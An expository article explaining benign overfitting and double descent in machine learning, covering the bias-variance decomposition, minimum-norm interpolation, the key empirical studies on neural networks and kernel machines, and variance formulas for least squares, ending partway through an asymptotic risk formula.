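# Benign overfitting: why test error can stay flat or fall after a model fits its training data perfectly

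## Test risk, bias, variance and the expected U-shaped curve

Benign overfitting occurs when a model reproduces its training data exactly, errors included, and still predicts new data almost as well as any model could. Overfitting ordinarily means that a model has followed the accidents of its training sample so closely that it predicts new data less well, and statisticians long took a perfect fit to noisy data as the clearest sign of it. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and predict well anyway. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that classical learning theory cannot account for this. The expectation that a perfect fit to noisy data harms prediction rests on splitting test error into terms such as bias and variance, and on a claim about how those terms behave.

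### Training data, noise and risk

A learning problem starts with n training examples, each pairing an input x, usually a list of measurements, with a label y that the model should learn to predict. In an example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, the input is a mango's color and softness, and the label records whether the mango turned out to be good. The standard assumption is that the training examples and all future cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

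The input rarely fully determines the label. For example, two mangoes of the same color and softness can taste different. We therefore write the label as y = f*(x) + ε, where f*(x) is the average label among all cases with input x, and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². Experimenters also add label noise on purpose, such as by flipping a fraction of the labels in a classification task.

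The test risk of a trained model f̂ is its expected squared error, E[(y − f̂(x))²], on a new draw from the same distribution; for a classifier it is the error rate. If a model predicts g at input x, its expected squared error there is σ² + (f*(x) − g)², which is smallest when g = f*(x). The lowest attainable test risk, the Bayes risk, is therefore σ². In classification, if chance flips one correct label in ten, no classifier can have a test risk below 10%. Excess risk is the test risk minus the Bayes risk. For linear models, the theory instead subtracts the risk of the best linear predictor. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) notes that classical analysis focused mostly on whether a method is consistent, meaning that its excess risk goes to zero as n grows.

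Training error is a poor substitute for test risk. A model that gives every query the label of the nearest training example has zero training error whatever the data. In their lecture notes *Modeling Basics*, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015) warn that the training-error curve has the wrong height and shape in almost all real examples, so it cannot even rank models reliably.

### Splitting the risk into three terms

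A trained model depends on the sample that happened to arrive. Imagine drawing a fresh training set of size n many times over, training a model on each, and averaging their predictions at a fixed input x. Call the average f̄(x). The error of any single model on a new label at x then splits into three pieces:

y − f̂(x) = ε + [f*(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side produces three squares and three cross products, and each cross product averages to zero. The new label's noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the training set, so its products with the two brackets vanish. The first bracket is a fixed number once x is fixed, and the second bracket has mean zero because f̄(x) is by definition the average of f̂(x). Their product vanishes too. What survives is

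E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + [f*(x) − f̄(x)]² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

The terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and variance measures how much individual models' predictions vary around that average. Averaging over x gives the same decomposition for the whole test risk. Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that using a constant σ² means assuming the noise is independent of the input. If that assumption fails, the first term becomes the noise variance at x and the other two terms stay the same.

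The bias-variance decomposition is an identity for squared error. Classification error does not split as cleanly, but Neal's master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), shows that it is at most four times the corresponding squared-error risk, so bias and variance are still informative about classifiers.

A small example shows why accepting some bias can be useful. Suppose we estimate a mean whose true value is 1 from four observations with noise variance 1. The sample average has variance 1/4. If we multiply it by a constant c, the average prediction becomes c, so the squared bias is (1 − c)² and the variance is c²/4. The excess risk is (1 − c)² + c²/4, and predicting a new observation adds an unavoidable 1 from the noise.

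| c | squared bias | variance | excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The plain average (c = 1) is unbiased, but it has higher risk than an estimator that shrinks it toward zero. The benefit of shrinking depends on having little data. With a hundred observations, the best c is about 0.99, and shrinking barely reduces the risk.

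### Least squares and the U-shaped curve

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of p features, and least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared training errors. Suppose the inputs stay fixed and only the noise changes between training sets. Let X be the n-by-p matrix whose rows are the inputs, with p ≤ n and linearly independent columns. The fitted values are Hy, where y is the vector of n labels and H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects y onto the p-dimensional column space of X.

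The noise enters the fit as Hε. As a vector of n independent entries it has expected squared length nσ², spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, and the projection keeps p of them. The noise left in the fit thus has expected squared length pσ². Averaged over the n training inputs, the variance is

σ²p/n

Each parameter adds σ²/n to the risk, whether or not its feature is related to the label. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, that is 0.01 per parameter. A feature that lowers the average squared bias by 0.05 therefore reduces the risk by 0.04 overall, while forty irrelevant features raise it by 0.40 because they don't reduce the bias.

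Adding features can only lower the squared bias at the training inputs or leave it unchanged, because a larger space always contains a fit to f* at least as close. The early features usually account for most of the reduction, while the variance rises linearly with the number of features. The sum of squared bias and variance therefore falls, reaches a minimum and then rises, which gives the textbook U-shaped curve.

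The curve ends at p = n, where H becomes the identity and the fit passes through every label. The bias at the training inputs is then zero and the variance is σ², so the expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs is 2σ², twice the Bayes risk. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, observes that this error is the same for every model that fits its training labels exactly, whatever its size, because its prediction at each training input is the noisy training label. With fixed inputs, then, a perfect fit to noisy data is never harmless. Curth adds that much of the textbook intuition comes from this setting, whereas machine learning tests models on newly drawn inputs. There, an exact fit to the training labels does not determine the prediction, and the variance of linear regression can fall again once p exceeds n.

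### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on neural networks

The idea that reducing one kind of error increases another dates back in statistics to at least the early 1950s, when Ulf Grenander called it an "uncertainty principle." It became established in machine learning mainly through *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992), which applied the bias-variance decomposition to neural networks, models built from layers of simple units whose connection weights are adjusted during training. The paper predicted that a network with few hidden units, the units between input and output, will be biased because it can express few functions, and that a network with enough hidden units to fit every training point risks high variance.

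They tested this first on artificial data, where they knew the truth and could compute bias and variance directly. Each training set held 100 points in a rectangle, labeled by whether they lay above or below a sine curve. In a noisy version, they moved each point slightly at random before labeling it, which made the labels near the curve uncertain. They trained models on 100 independent training sets and compared the average output with the known truth. For the k-nearest-neighbor method, which averages the labels of the k closest training points, bias rose and variance fell as k grew. Two or three neighbors worked best on the clean task and eight or nine on the noisy one. The best neural network was also simpler on the noisy task, with one hidden unit instead of the 15 that worked best on the clean task.

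The other experiment used 1,200 handwritten digits from twelve people, stored as 16-by-16 black-and-white images, with each pixel flipped with probability 0.2 to make the task harder. Models trained on 200 images at a time and were tested on the 600 held-out images. Nearest-neighbor and kernel methods again produced clean U-shaped curves. A network with four hidden units reached its lowest total error after about 100 training steps. After that, its variance kept rising while its fit to the training data kept improving.

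The results by network size, up to 24 hidden units, were less clear. Geman and colleagues reported that bias fell and variance rose as expected, but also noted a dip in variance among the largest networks, which they attributed to convergence problems and their choice to stop training early. Neal reads the same plot as showing a decline in variance over roughly its last two thirds. A fully connected network with 256 inputs, 24 hidden units and ten outputs has about 6,400 weights, while 200 training images with ten target values each supply 2,000 numbers to fit. The largest networks were therefore already well past the size at which overfitting should be a problem on the classical account. The experiment could not show how a perfect fit affects test error, because for every size the experimenters stopped training at the step with the lowest total error, well short of convergence.

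What readers remembered was the general verdict that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

### From a trade-off to a rule against perfect fits

Neal finds that most of the standard textbooks present the trade-off, usually as a general rule that more flexible methods have higher variance and lower bias. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman go further in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. In a line that Curth quotes, they write that any model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly".

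Statistical learning theory also appeared to support the rule. Its main results bound the gap between training error and test risk for all models in a class at once, and the bound grows with the class's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. For a class that can fit any labels, the bound guarantees nothing useful. As Neal notes, though, a growing upper bound shows only that this method of proof guarantees less for larger models, and the risk itself may not grow.

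By 2018, everyday practice conflicted with the rule. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) wrote that much of the literature considered perfect fits to have poor statistical properties and dismissed them out of hand. Yet the recommended way to train a deep network at the time was to begin by fitting the training data perfectly.

### An identity and an empirical claim

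The decomposition is an algebraic identity that holds for any estimator under squared error. Its three terms always add up to the risk, but the identity doesn't determine how they change as a model grows. A fall in bias need not raise the variance, because the total can change from one model to the next. In the shrinkage example, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.36 at c = 1.2, and lowering c to 1 reduces both.

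The trade-off therefore has to be shown separately for each method and each way of making it more complex. The evidence is good for nearest neighbors, kernel regression and splines, at least for predictions at the training inputs. At other inputs, the trade-off can fail even for very simple methods. Curth simulated 100 training examples with five features and strong noise, and applied k-nearest neighbors to new inputs. Variance fell as σ²/k, as in the standard account, but bias was lowest at intermediate k, because a new input has no exact match in the training set and the average of several neighbors can be closer to it than the single nearest one. Moving from one neighbor to a handful therefore reduced both bias and variance, without any excess of parameters. Whether bias and variance trade off in wide neural networks also has to be measured.

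### Interpolation and the minimum-norm solution

A model interpolates when f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example, noise included. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which this first becomes possible; *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) defines it as the complexity at which training error reaches zero. Interpolating in linear regression means solving n equations for p unknown weights, so the threshold is p = n. Models larger than that are overparameterized. Researchers have found that test risk can peak near the threshold and then fall a second time, a pattern called double descent.

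Fitting the training data perfectly determines almost nothing about a model's predictions on other inputs. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) gives a simple example of a perfect fit that predicts badly, a function that returns the training label at each training input and zero everywhere else. Above the interpolation threshold, linear regression has infinitely many exact fits, so its test error depends on which one the training procedure returns.

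A toy case with one example and two weights makes this concrete. Let the input be (1, 2) and the label 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit perfectly. At a new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 3 and 5. Among all exact fits, (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean length, and it is the minimum-norm interpolator. In general, when the rows of X are linearly independent, it is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Any other exact fit can be written as β̂ + v. Both fit the data, so Xv = 0. Since β̂ is a linear combination of the rows of X, it is perpendicular to v. The squared length of β̂ + v is therefore the squared length of β̂ plus that of v, so no exact fit is shorter than β̂.

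Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution without any instruction to prefer short vectors. On the loss ½‖y − Xβ‖² with step size η, each update is

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + ηXᵀ(y − Xβₜ)

The added term is always a combination of the rows of X, which are the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs. The training errors shrink toward zero if η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The limit fits the data exactly and has the form Xᵀa, so XXᵀa = y. The only solution is a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which gives β̂.

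The exact fit that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. In the toy case every update points along (1, 2), so a run that begins at (2, −1), perpendicular to that direction, ends at (3, 1). Neal gives the general result: gradient descent reaches the exact fit nearest to its starting point, and training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs. If the starting weights are random, that part adds variance separate from the variance due to label noise. Geman and colleagues had described the same problem for polynomials with a degree higher than the number of data points, where many curves fit and the one that training reaches may depend on the algorithm and its initialization.

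For deep networks, no comparably short argument identifies the solution that training reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes the training algorithm's implicit preference in one of its four organizing questions. For least squares started from zero, that preference has an exact formula, so one can calculate the variance.

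## Test error measured beyond a perfect fit

Gradient descent picks one exact fit out of infinitely many, and around 2016 researchers had no theory for determining whether the fit it picks for a large network would predict well. Over the next few years, several groups measured the test error of models trained to zero or near-zero training error.

### Random labels and real ones

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 held-out images in ten classes. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network with about 1.65 million weights (33 per training image), fitted all 50,000 random labels with the training recipe unchanged. They had expected training to stall or at least slow down badly, because the random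 labels had no relation to the images. Trained on the real labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and it classified 85.75% of the held-out images correctly.

They repeated the comparison with a plain fully connected network and on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The accuracies below are percentages from runs without explicit regularization such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

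| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | real | 100 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100 | 9.78 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | real | 100 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | random | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | real | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Regularization improved test accuracy, but the networks reached most of that accuracy without it. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception to 89.05% on CIFAR-10, and the full set of regularizers raised Inception v3 to 77.84% on ImageNet.

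Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the ability to fit random labels troubled theorists. If training could only reach simple functions, training error on random labels would be high. It isn't, so the classical capacity bounds don't help with the real labels either.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They project the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide and sort them by position. The network has one hidden unit per example, whose output is zero up to a threshold just below that example's position and rises linearly after it. Each unit is therefore zero on all earlier examples and positive on its own, so the n-by-n matrix of unit outputs is triangular with a positive diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so for any n labels, some choice of output weights reproduces them.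 The projection uses d weights, and the thresholds and output weights add n each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the total is 102,352.

Few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so the real-label runs provide little evidence about fitting noise. In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues replaced each label at random with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every setting, while test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The gradual rise shows that networks that had memorized many wrong labels still learned from the signal that remained.

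### Kernel machines and noisy labels

None of this needs a deep network. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found the same behavior in kernel machines, an older and much simpler method. A kernel K(x, z) scores the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

f̂(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

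Fitting n training points exactly means solving n linear equations for n weights. The solution is the minimum-norm interpolator, the function with the smallest norm, in the function space the kernel defines, among those that fit the data exactly. The experiments used a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²), and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/s), where s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

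On six datasets of images, speech and text, kernel models that fit their training data exactly had test error at or near the lowest reached with any amount of training. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the exact fit had 1.24% error with a Gaussian kernel and 1.57% with a Laplacian kernel. On a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, where kernels do badly, the exact Gaussian fit had 51.6% error, compared with 50.7% for the best early-stopped version.

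They then added noise by replacing a fraction of the labels with uniformly random ones. With ten classes, replacing 10% makes about 9% wrong, since one replacement in ten is correct. A classifier with error e on clean labels has error 0.09 + 0.9e on the noisy labels, provided the noise has not changed its predictions. Comparing the measured error with this value shows how much harm fitting the wrong labels did. The table makes this comparison for their results with 15,000 MNIST training digits, and includes the nearest-neighbor rule, which also has zero training error.

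| Method | Error, clean labels | Error with 10% random labels, if fitting them did no harm | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel | 2.39% | 11.15% | 11.41% |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.07% | 10.86% | 12.16% |
| Nearest neighbor | 4.60% | 13.14% | 21.21% |

Memorizing about 1,350 wrong labels raised test error by about a quarter of a percentage point for the Laplacian kernel, 1.3 points for the Gaussian kernel, and eight points for the nearest-neighbor rule. A perfect fit can therefore be nearly harmless or quite harmful on the same data, depending on how the method predicts between training points.

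Belkin, Ma and Mandal also showed that the norm of the fitted function, a measure of its size, is a poor guide to its test error. On a synthetic problem with two well-separated classes, 1% label noise increased the norm of the exact Gaussian fit more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at the lowest attainable level. They proved that with noisy labels the norm must grow almost exponentially with the number of training examples, so any bound that scales with the norm eventually becomes too loose to be useful. How easily a kernel fit noise also had little effect on its test error. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 7 passes through the data to fit random labels and 4 to fit the real ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 873 and 20, yet the two had about the same test error.

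### The double-descent curve

These experiments used models already large enough to fit all their training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) instead varied model size from far below the interpolation threshold to far above it, and coined the term "double descent".

The clearest example in "Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off" uses random Fourier features, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training sets only the N output weights, by least squares, and takes the minimum-norm solution when N exceeds the number of training examples. With 10,000 MNIST digits for training, test risk fell as N grew, then rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model classified digits about as badly as random guessing. As N grew further, test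 risk dropped below its earlier minimum. The Gaussian kernel machine, which is the limit as N goes to infinity, did better than every finite N tested. The test-risk curve had the same shape on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of house-number, speech and text data.

The length (norm) of the weight vector also peaked at the threshold and then shrank. With more features, more weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the shortest of them can be shorter. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with one input variable, using a similar type of random feature. The norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve was visibly smoother.

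Networks with both layers trained behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, there are 40,000 numbers to fit, and a network with one hidden layer of about 50 units has just enough weights to match them. Test risk peaked at that size. Because small networks often get stuck during training, Belkin and colleagues started each network below that size from the weights of the next smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. This change of procedure could have caused the peak, so they repeated the MNIST run with random starts throughout. The peak remained, with more scatter.

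They also reported the curve for random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees. The horizontal axis first counts the leaves in a tree until the model fits every example, then counts the trees averaged together. The second descent in this case comes from averaging, and *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (2021) disputes that it is double descent.

Belkin and colleagues thought the pattern had gone unnoticed because statisticians usually regularize, because the peak is narrow, and because practitioners stop training neural networks when test error stops improving. In a published reply, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) pointed out that physicists and pattern-recognition researchers had seen it long before. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found the peak experimentally for classifiers fitted by minimum-norm linear regression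 on artificial data, plotting risk against n rather than model size. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings with very many features, the minimum-norm solution improves as n moves away from p in either direction. By 1998, Skurichina and Duin had shown that adding purely random features can improve a classifier at the threshold, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data much like the later ones. Loog and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with going significantly further by showing the pattern in two-layer networks and forests.

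### Model size, training time and sample size

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested networks that practitioners used at the time. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, from very narrow up to its standard width of 64, along with five-layer convolutional networks and transformers for translation. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), far longer than usual. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels wrong, test error fell as the networks widened, rose to a peak where training error first approached zero, and then fell again.

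Parameter count does not determine where this peak occurs, because the same network may or may not fit the data depending on how long it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, nearly zero training error. In practice they took "nearly zero" to mean at most 10%. They hypothesized that increasing effective model complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, n, but may lower or raise test error when it is near n. They could not say how wide the region near n is, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute there.

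Unlike the parameter count, effective complexity increases with training time, so the definition predicts that a single large network will pass through the peak as it trains. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose and fell again over the epochs. Medium-sized networks, which could only just reach zero training error, had an ordinary U-shaped test error curve and did best with early stopping. The smallest networks improved throughout training. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduced the pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same noise level. Networks above the threshold width went through epoch-wise double descent, and narrower ones could not reduce test error within 4,000 epochs.

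Increasing n also moves the peak, so extra data can hurt. More examples generally lower the test-error curve, but fitting them takes a larger model, so the peak shifts toward larger sizes. A transformer that easily fits 4,000 sentence pairs may barely fit 18,000, which puts it near the new peak. On a German-to-English task, Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of transformer sizes for which 4.5 times as much data gave worse test loss. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, quadrupling the data did not help over some range of sizes. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that extra data can also hurt a linear model with a fixed number of features.

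### How label noise changes the peak

Wrong labels make the peak taller and push it toward larger models, since noisy labels are harder to fit. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without added noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a flat stretch in test error near the threshold, and with 5% wrong labels a peak appeared. Their summary of where peaks turned up includes these cases:

| Network and data | Label noise | Peak in model size | Peak in training time |
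|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | none | no | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | none | yes | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Transformer, translation | none | yes | no |

*Deep Double Descent: Where Bigger Models and More Data Hurt* reports no peak in test error over training time in any of the noise-free settings tested for one. Peaks that appeared as model size increased depended less on noise, although OpenAI's companion post, *Deep double descent*, describes them as smaller and easy to miss without it.

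*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), a repetition of these experiments, reports a peak in test error for five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with no added label noise, where Nakkiran and colleagues had found none for similar networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. The paper suggests that labeling mistakes already in CIFAR-10 caused the peak. At 10% and 20% added noise, the peak grew and moved right, as in the earlier work.

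Nakkiran and colleagues saw label noise as a convenient way to make the target hard for the model, and doubted that its randomness matters. On this view, if the labels were scrambled by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to represent, the peak in test error would be the same. The labels would contain no true noise, since anyone who knew the rule could undo it, but they would be indistinguishable from noisy labels to the network. The peaks that appear without label noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation are consistent with this view.

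### Where the second descent is weak or missing

Nakkiran and colleagues report that peaks in test error often vanish when training stops at the best moment, and that they never saw extra training data raise test error in that case. They found one exception, the noise-free ResNets on CIFAR-100, where test error still peaked as model size grew, even with optimal stopping.

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and stochastic gradient descent already regularize them. For ImageNet, Belkin and colleagues had suggested instead that many networks were still below the interpolation threshold, because fitting a million examples in a thousand classes might take a billion parameters, more than those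 networks have. That estimate looks too high, at least when a perfect fit means classifying every training image correctly, since Inception v3 matched 95% of a million random ImageNet labels.

The fitting method also matters. Loog and colleagues note that the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, improved steadily in experiments where minimum-norm regression showed a peak in test error.

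Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, traced the curve's shape to the training loss. Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, using data in which many subjects leave the study before the event happens. Liu and colleagues simulated 3,500 subjects, about 55% of whom had no observed event, and trained four neural survival models at increasing widths without regularization. In all four, training loss fell toward its lowest possible value. For the PC-Hazard model, test loss fell, rose and fell again, but it settled above its first minimum. DeepSurv showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In the two models that divide time into intervals and predict a probability for each, test loss dipped briefly after the threshold and then rose steeply.

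Liu and colleagues explain that a squared loss reaches zero at finite weights, whereas these likelihood-based losses only approach their lower limit as the weights grow without bound. DeepSurv, for example, pushed its training loss toward zero by making increasingly extreme predictions, although the true hazard function that generated the data had a training loss of about 6.65. Liu and colleagues proved that none of the four models reaches its minimum loss with bounded weights. Because this is true of all four, the proof cannot explain why PC-Hazard had a clear second descent and the interval models did not. They explain that difference with an informal argument about how flat each loss becomes.

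The claim is also hard to extend to classification. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also has no finite minimum when a network can fit every label, yet Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets with it and found a clear second descent in the error rate. Liu and colleagues write that Belkin and colleagues saw the error rate fall steadily where the squared loss peaked, but the 2018 experiments show peaks in both. Part of the difference may be due to what each group measured. A likelihood loss can grow without limit when a model is confident and wrong, while each mistake counts only once toward the error rate, so test loss can rise with model size even as the share of wrong answers falls.

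## Why variance peaks and then falls in linear regression

For least squares with random Gaussian inputs, a short calculation gives the whole double-descent curve. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) does this calculation exactly for any n and p, extending a formula that Breiman and Freedman had derived for p ≤ n.

### The variance on each side of the threshold

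Let each input x be a list of p independent standard normal numbers, and let its label be y = xᵀβ + ε, where β is the true parameter vector and ε is the label noise. The squared length of β is denoted r². A fitted vector β̂ predicts the noise-free label of a new input with error xᵀ(β̂ − β). Because the coordinates of x are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average square of this error, called the excess risk, is ‖β̂ − β‖², the squared distance between the fitted and true vectors.

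When p is below n, least squares gives β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The fit is unbiased, and its variance is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. The j-th of these entries equals 1/d², where d is the distance from the j-th column of X to the space that the other p − 1 columns span. The column is a vector of n standard normal numbers, and removing its projection onto p − 1 dimensions leaves n − p + 1 dimensions, so d² is a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard normals. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares averages 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and has an infinite average if k is 1 or 2. Each diagonal entry therefore averages 1/(n − p − 1), and adding up p of them gives

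variance = σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

With fixed inputs, the variance was σ²p/n. With random inputs, the divisor is roughly n − p instead of n. It approaches zero as p approaches n, so the variance rises sharply.

Past the threshold, substituting y = Xβ + ε into the minimum-norm interpolator Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives

β̂ = Pβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The expected squared length of the noise term is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The same geometric argument applies with rows in place of columns. There are n entries, each averaging 1/(p − n − 1), so

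variance = σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

This is the earlier formula with n and p swapped. The expected variance is infinite when p is n − 1, n, or n + 1.

The signal term brings in a bias. The matrix P projects onto the space that the n training inputs span, so the fit recovers only the part of β inside that space. A random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space captures, on average, a fraction n/p of a vector's squared length. The fit loses the rest:

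squared bias = r²(1 − n/p)

The lost part is perpendicular to the noise term, so the excess risk is the sum of the two. This split averages over the label noise with the training inputs fixed, as in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2022). Averaging over the training inputs as well would move a share n/p of the squared bias into the variance without changing the total.

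### One hundred examples

Take n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5. Always predicting zero then has an excess risk of 5.

| p | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk, new inputs | Excess risk, training inputs | Squared length of β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 6.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.90 | 15.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.45 | 11.57 | 1.00 | 15.66 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 | 1.00 | 3.51 |
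| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Near the threshold, the fitted model is at least twice as bad as always predicting zero. Between p = 110 and p = 1,000, the variance falls a hundredfold, but the squared bias rises tenfold. The best model past the threshold has about 183 features and an excess risk of 3.49, more than three times that of the model with 50 features. At p = 1,000, the fitted vector has a squared length of 0.61, compared with 5 for the true one, so the model predicts values close to zero and has almost the same risk as always predicting zero.

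Each row of the table is a different problem, because the true vector has as many coordinates as the model. Chen (2024) points out in *A note on benign overfitting* that the result depends on holding the total signal fixed as p grows, so the average signal per coordinate shrinks.

### Small singular values and the peak

With one example and one parameter, the exact fit is β̂ = y/x = β + ε/x. If x happens to be 0.1, the fit multiplies the noise by ten. A larger data matrix does the same thing along several directions at once. It stretches each of them by a factor called a singular value, and fitting the labels means dividing by that factor. If s₁, s₂, … are the nonzero singular values of X, the variance for that X is

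σ²(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

For large matrices of independent entries, the smallest nonzero singular value is close to |√n − √p| and the largest is close to √n + √p. With n = 100 examples, the smallest is about 2.9 at p = 50, 0.51 at p = 90, 0.49 at p = 110, 4.1 at p = 200 and 21.6 at p = 1,000. At p = n it is usually below 0.1, so the fit multiplies the noise in that direction by more than ten. Most of the variance comes from a few directions with small singular values. At p = 90, the 45 largest singular values account for less than a tenth of the variance.

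A small singular value corresponds to a direction in which the training inputs barely vary. The data contain little information about the parameter in that direction, but an exact or nearly exact fit estimates it anyway.

*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) uses the smallest singular value to explain both the location of the peak and the shape of the curve. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) reaches a similar result for gradient descent, whose excess risk depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. That eigenvalue falls and then rises as the number of features grows. The paper conjectures that the features in a neural network's intermediate layers play the same role, but cautions that their smallest eigenvalue may not track the network's size. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized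 Double Descent* (2023) shows that under other assumptions about the data, the peak can lie below the threshold p = n.

### Why the variance falls again

If the single training example has p features instead of one, the noise adds the vector εx/‖x‖² to the fitted coefficients. This vector has squared length ε²/‖x‖², which is 100ε² when x is the single number 0.1. Adding a second feature with value 1 raises ‖x‖² from 0.01 to 1.01 and reduces the squared length to about 0.99ε².

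With 100 features of typical size 1, the model can fit noise of 1 in a training label using weights of only about 0.01 each. At that training input, the 100 contributions have the same sign and add up to 1, so the model reproduces the noisy label exactly. At a new input, their signs are random and most of them cancel, so the noise typically changes the prediction by only about 0.1.

With more examples, too, the shortest exact fit shrinks as the number of features grows, as it did in the random-feature experiments. Hastie and colleagues describe the interpolator as becoming, in a sense, more regularized as p grows. Past the threshold its expected squared length is

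r²n/p + σ²n/(p − n − 1)

Both terms shrink as p grows. The extra features help by reducing the second term, which is the variance. However, they also reduce the first term, which is what remains of the signal, because the interpolator shrinks the true part of the labels as well as the noise.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

The calculation so far needed Gaussian inputs, but Hastie and colleagues show that the Gaussian assumption is not essential. Their features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 and satisfy a mild condition on extreme values. As n and p grow together with p/n approaching γ, the excess risk approaches

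σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

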